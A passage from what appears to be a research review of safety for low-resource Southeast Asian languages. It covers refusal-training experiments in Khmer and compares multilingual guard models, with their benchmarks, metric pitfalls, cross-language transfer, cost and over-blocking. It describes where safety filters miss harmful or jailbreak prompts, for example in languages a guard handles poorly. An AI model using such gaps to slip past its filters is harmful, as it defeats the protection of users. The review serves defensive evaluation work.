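If B were much safer than A, the model's weak knowledge of Khmer would have been the obstacle. If C were safer than B, the timing of the safety examples would matter, as Lucas and colleagues believe. Researchers should also fine-tune all three versions on more harmless Khmer text and test them again, because refusals learned in pretraining might last longer even if they were no stronger at first.

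The team could then use version B to compare MPO, consistency training, pathway training and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Khmer speakers would grade the answers, counting harmful help, irrelevant answers and needless refusals separately, because combining them would leave the dispute over MPO unresolved.

The researchers should repeat the comparison in Javanese, which is related to the widely used Indonesian, and in a much smaller language such as Mentawai. If 100 examples worked nearly as well as 10,000, a few speakers could write enough for their own language in a week or two. If even 10,000 made little difference in Mentawai, the money would be better spent on collecting ordinary text or on safeguards outside the model.

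## Whether guard models can protect low-resource languages

If a developer can't train a model to refuse reliably in Khmer, it can add a guard model as a filter instead. The guard model reads the user's prompt before the main model receives it, the main model's answer before the user sees it, or both. It labels the text safe or unsafe, and may also name a type of harm or give a score.

A guard that is weak in the user's language can still help by checking the model's answers. Vij and colleagues found that models often replied in English to prompts in Cantonese, Japanese or Telugu, and a guard that worked only in English could catch such replies when they were harmful.

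A developer may prefer a guard to retraining because it leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, as it did with Llama in school maths. One guard can also protect several models, including commercial ones whose weights the developer can't change. But a guard protects only the service that runs it, and anyone who downloads an open model can use the model without the guard.

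### How a good score can hide a bad language

Researchers usually rate guards by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. But a single F1 for several languages mostly reflects the language with the most prompts, as these invented figures show:

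| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 855 | 40 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Khmer | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Both | 1,000 | 875 | 45 | 95% | 88% | 91% |

The guard has an overall F1 of 91% but misses four out of five harmful prompts in Khmer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a new multilingual guard, warns that a guard can do well in English and much worse in other languages if its training never covered borderline cases in those languages. HaloGuard's developers therefore compared its English scores with its scores on a 17-language test throughout training.

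### SEALGuard

Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, turned SeaLLM, the regional model from Alibaba, into a guard for prompts. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + A × B

A square matrix of SeaLLM's width has 3,584 rows and columns, or about 12.8 million weights. With the setting that Shan and colleagues chose, A is 3,584 by 8 and B is 8 by 3,584. Together they have 57,344 weights, under 0.5% of the full matrix. The team could therefore train a 7-billion-parameter model on two consumer graphics cards while keeping most of what the model had learned about the region's languages.

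For training and testing, they built SEALSBench from 29,604 English prompts: 18,846 harmless ones, 8,959 harmful ones and 1,799 jailbreaks. Google Translate put them into Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The team used 5% of the prompts for training and another 5% for choosing the best version, which left 266,444 for the test. These are the results over all ten languages:

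| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard (7B) | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49% | 91% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 96% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 45% | 36% | 40% |

SEALGuard had the highest F1 score in every language. Of the harmful prompts other than jailbreaks, the larger Llama Guard caught 59% in English and an average of 50% in the other nine languages. OpenAI's service caught 60% in English and an average of 29% in the other nine.

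Language explains only a small part of SEALGuard's lead over Llama Guard, which missed 41% of these prompts even in English. Llama Guard follows Meta's definition of harm, whereas SEALGuard learned from examples labelled the same way as the test. All the harmless prompts came from one collection of everyday instructions and the harmful ones from other collections, so SEALGuard could also have learned to tell the collections apart by style.

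Native speakers did not check the translations. The same software translated the training and test prompts, so SEALGuard may have learned to recognize machine-translated Khmer and could do worse on Khmer as people type it. The result shows that LoRA can train a regional model to do a labelling task in ten languages with little data, but it is weak evidence that SEALGuard would protect users in ordinary use.

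### SEA-Guard

Tasawong and colleagues tried to avoid the faults of translated data by generating prompts about the region itself. They trained SEA-Guard in three sizes, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on text in Burmese, English, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models did most of the work:

1. Software picked a country, one of 53 topics (such as festivals, religion or elections), a type of request and a target label of safe, sensitive or harmful. It favoured combinations with few examples so far.
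2. A language model expanded this into detailed instructions, and SEA-LION followed them to write prompts in English and a local language. It wrote as six kinds of people, from a foreign visitor to locals of different ages.
3. Four models wrote answers to the prompts.
4. A model judged each prompt and answer ten times, on a five-point scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). An average above 0.66 counted as harmful and one below 0.33 as safe.
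5. Other checks removed prompts that did not fit their country or label, and prompts that a simple program could classify from individual words.

If six of the ten judgments were 1, three were 0.75 and one was 0.5, the average would be 0.875, so the item would count as harmful. Repeating the judgment reveals borderline cases, since the model may give them different scores.

The process left 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers then reviewed 100 examples each. They judged about 80% to be good, 12% to have weak writing but correct labels, and 8% to be poor in both respects. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

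The table compares guard models on SEA-SafeguardBench in the seven regional languages. The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve, and 100 is the best possible.

| Guard | General prompts | Clear-cut local prompts | Prompts about local taboos | Answers about local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 72.5 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.3 | 86.4 | 40.3 | – |
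| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 90.4 | 95.6 | 44.1 | 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 82.5 | 96.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0 | 98.0 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 93.6 | 99.0 | 61.7 | 73.2 |

SEA-Guard leads in every column, but its makers also created the benchmark. The training data and the test use the same three labels and cover the same seven countries, so SEA-Guard, unlike the other guards, was trained on the idea of harm that the test uses. The team also tried several base models and kept those that did well on the test sets, which tends to inflate scores. SEA-Guard's lead over the best rival is 1 to 3 points in each column, small enough for these advantages to matter.

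At the cut-off used, SEA-Guard also flagged more harmless text. It must have caught about 85% of the harmful general prompts in Burmese, judging by its F1 and false-alarm rate, compared with 57% for Llama Guard 3. But it wrongly flagged 29% of the harmless ones, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 3. A stricter cut-off would lower both of SEA-Guard's figures, but it would probably still do better than Llama Guard, since its area score for Burmese was 92 against 86. SEA-Guard also flagged 49% of the prompts about local taboos that the benchmark did not count as harmful, though many of these were "sensitive" prompts that a cautious developer might want to block.

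SEA-Guard's training data was all about local culture, so the general prompts tested it on unfamiliar harms. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at judging general answers. The team also tested SEA-Guard on English text combined with pictures, although it had trained only on text. It came first in six of seven comparisons with general models, but these tests didn't include other guards. Its largest lead was 62 to 51, on instructions for household tasks, and its other leads were 3 points or less.

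### Thai and Singaporean guards

A national guard can concentrate on one country's languages and use a much smaller model. *Typhoon 2* (2024), the report on a family of Thai models from the company SCB 10X, includes a small guard called Typhoon2-Safety. Its makers trained it on general harms and on topics that are sensitive in Thailand. These are F1 scores, with the first two columns averaged over five general tests:

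| Guard | General tests in English | General tests in Thai | Thai sensitive topics, in Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2-Safety | 75 | 74 | 89 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81 | 32 | 42 |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 72 | 67 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 72 | 58 | 48 |
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 51 |

WildGuard was the best of these guards in English but worse than guessing in Thai. Typhoon2-Safety did almost equally well in both languages. However, a language model translated the general tests, and Typhoon's makers wrote the test on sensitive topics. The other guards scored below chance on that test, probably because their policies do not treat many of those topics as harmful. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) offers another small Thai classifier, which judges only answers and reached an F1 of 85% on its makers' own data.

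*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) describes a guard that Singapore's government uses in its own services. The guard sends text to an OpenAI model, which converts it into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small classifier then uses these numbers to label the text. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes and retrains in under two minutes.

The team trained LionGuard 2 on only 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums. On RabakBench, a local test, its F1 was between 78% and 88% in Singlish, Chinese and Malay, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 64% to 70%. Both did worse in Tamil, where LionGuard 2 scored 67% and OpenAI's service scored 7%. Google's filter beat both in Tamil with 73%.

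Local text was far more useful than general safety data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80%, compared with 45% for public English datasets alone and 82% for both together. Adding machine translations of the comments into Malay and Tamil lowered the scores, so Tan and colleagues removed them. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity. The final training data had no separate Malay or Tamil examples, only words mixed into Singlish, so the good results in Malay came largely from the OpenAI model's earlier training.

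LionGuard 2 did less well on an outside test by Tasawong and colleagues. On general prompts in Malay, its area score was 79, compared with 91 for Llama Guard 3, and it wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless prompts. In Burmese, which it was not built for, it ranked clear-cut local prompts no better than chance. SEALGuard, SEA-Guard, Typhoon2-Safety and LionGuard 2 all did best on tests by their own makers or close colleagues, so these results can't show which guard is best for the region.

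### Languages a guard has never seen

No developer will collect safety data in all of the region's languages, so a guard would have to work in some of them without being trained on such data. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard to do this. They started from XLM-R, an older Meta model pretrained on 100 languages, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how close they were in the model's internal representation. They then trained the guard on translated safety data in 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each group.

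The larger version, with half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 86% in English across six tests. It scored between 83% and 86% in 11 languages absent from the safety training, including 86% in Javanese and 85% in Thai.

These averages make the transfer look better than it was. Some of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%. On that test, CREST scored 78% in English, 75% in Javanese and 69% in Thai, so in Thai it did hardly better than flagging every prompt. All these tests used machine translation. On a cultural test that was not a translation, the larger version of CREST scored 57% and the smaller version 69%.

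The grouping of languages mattered less than expected. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, a version of the guard trained only in Chinese averaged 85.8%, and one trained only in Hindi averaged 85.1%. Training in a well-resourced related language also worked about as well as training in the target language. In Sindhi, a South Asian language, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.1%, and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6%.

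Evidence from India suggests larger losses. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model in English and ten Indian languages, where it averaged an F1 of 88% on prompts. In six other South Asian languages, its scores included 84% in Nepali, 83% in Assamese, 77% in Dogri and 75% in Konkani. The paper describes the loss as about 4–8%, but in Konkani it is nearly 13 points. Detection of culture-specific harms transferred less well than detection of jailbreaks, as one would expect if those harms depend on local words.

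All the languages in the CREST tests were in XLM-R's pretraining data. That data also included Khmer, Lao and Burmese, but not Minangkabau or Enga. Like the model it protects, a guard can't detect a threat in a language it can't process. The danger is greatest when the main model handles the language better than the guard does, which can happen because developers usually choose a small guard to save time and money.

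### Delay, cost and over-blocking

LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens a second on one ordinary processor, so checking a 600-token answer takes about two seconds. Burmese and Khmer usually need more tokens for the same content, so checking them is slower and more expensive. Larger guards need more computing power, and SEALGuard is as large as many of the open models it might protect. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST is more than ten times as fast as the large guards.

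The repeated judging used to label SEA-Guard's training data scored 65 on the prompts about local taboos, against 62 for the finished guard. But it is over a hundred times slower than a single check, so it isn't practical in a live chat.

Over-blocking is harder to assess because some tests barely measure it. XSTest has 450 English prompts, of which 200 are harmful and 250 are harmless, including harmless ones with alarming words. Bramhecha and colleagues report that their guard blocked none of the harmless prompts and missed 41% of the harmful ones. These percentages are possible only if 449 prompts were counted as harmful and one as harmless. The guard flagged 263 prompts, so it must have blocked at least 63 of the 250 harmless ones, or 25%.

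False alarms would be a nuisance in ordinary use, where most prompts are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 Khmer prompts are harmful, and a guard catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless prompts. It would block about 50 harmless prompts and nine harmful ones. Developers could have the model answer flagged prompts cautiously instead of blocking them, at least on topics such as religion and history.

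### A test that would settle the question

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to mid-2025. Only five assessed the safety of prompts, which is half of what a guard model does, and only 7.7% of the datasets included any language from the least-resourced class. Burmese and Tagalog appeared once each. The later SEA-SafeguardBench includes both, but SEA-Guard's developers left out Khmer and Lao because they knew of no benchmark in either language.

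A team that had built none of the guards could fill this gap. Native speakers would write harmful and harmless prompts in Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Javanese and Minangkabau, the last of which few guards were trained on. The team would run the prompts through SEALGuard, SEA-Guard, CREST and Llama Guard, and through a simple alternative that translates each prompt into English for an English guard. For each language, the team would set every guard's cut-off to flag 5% of the harmless prompts, then compare how many harmful prompts each guard caught.

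The team should also test each guard together with a main model. Suppose a model answers 30% of harmful requests in Khmer and a guard catches 70% of all harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of the requests will still get a harmful answer. If the guard catches only the requests that the model already refuses, the figure stays at 30%. A guard built from the same base model as the main model may well miss the same requests, so the team should test pairs that share a base model and pairs that don't.
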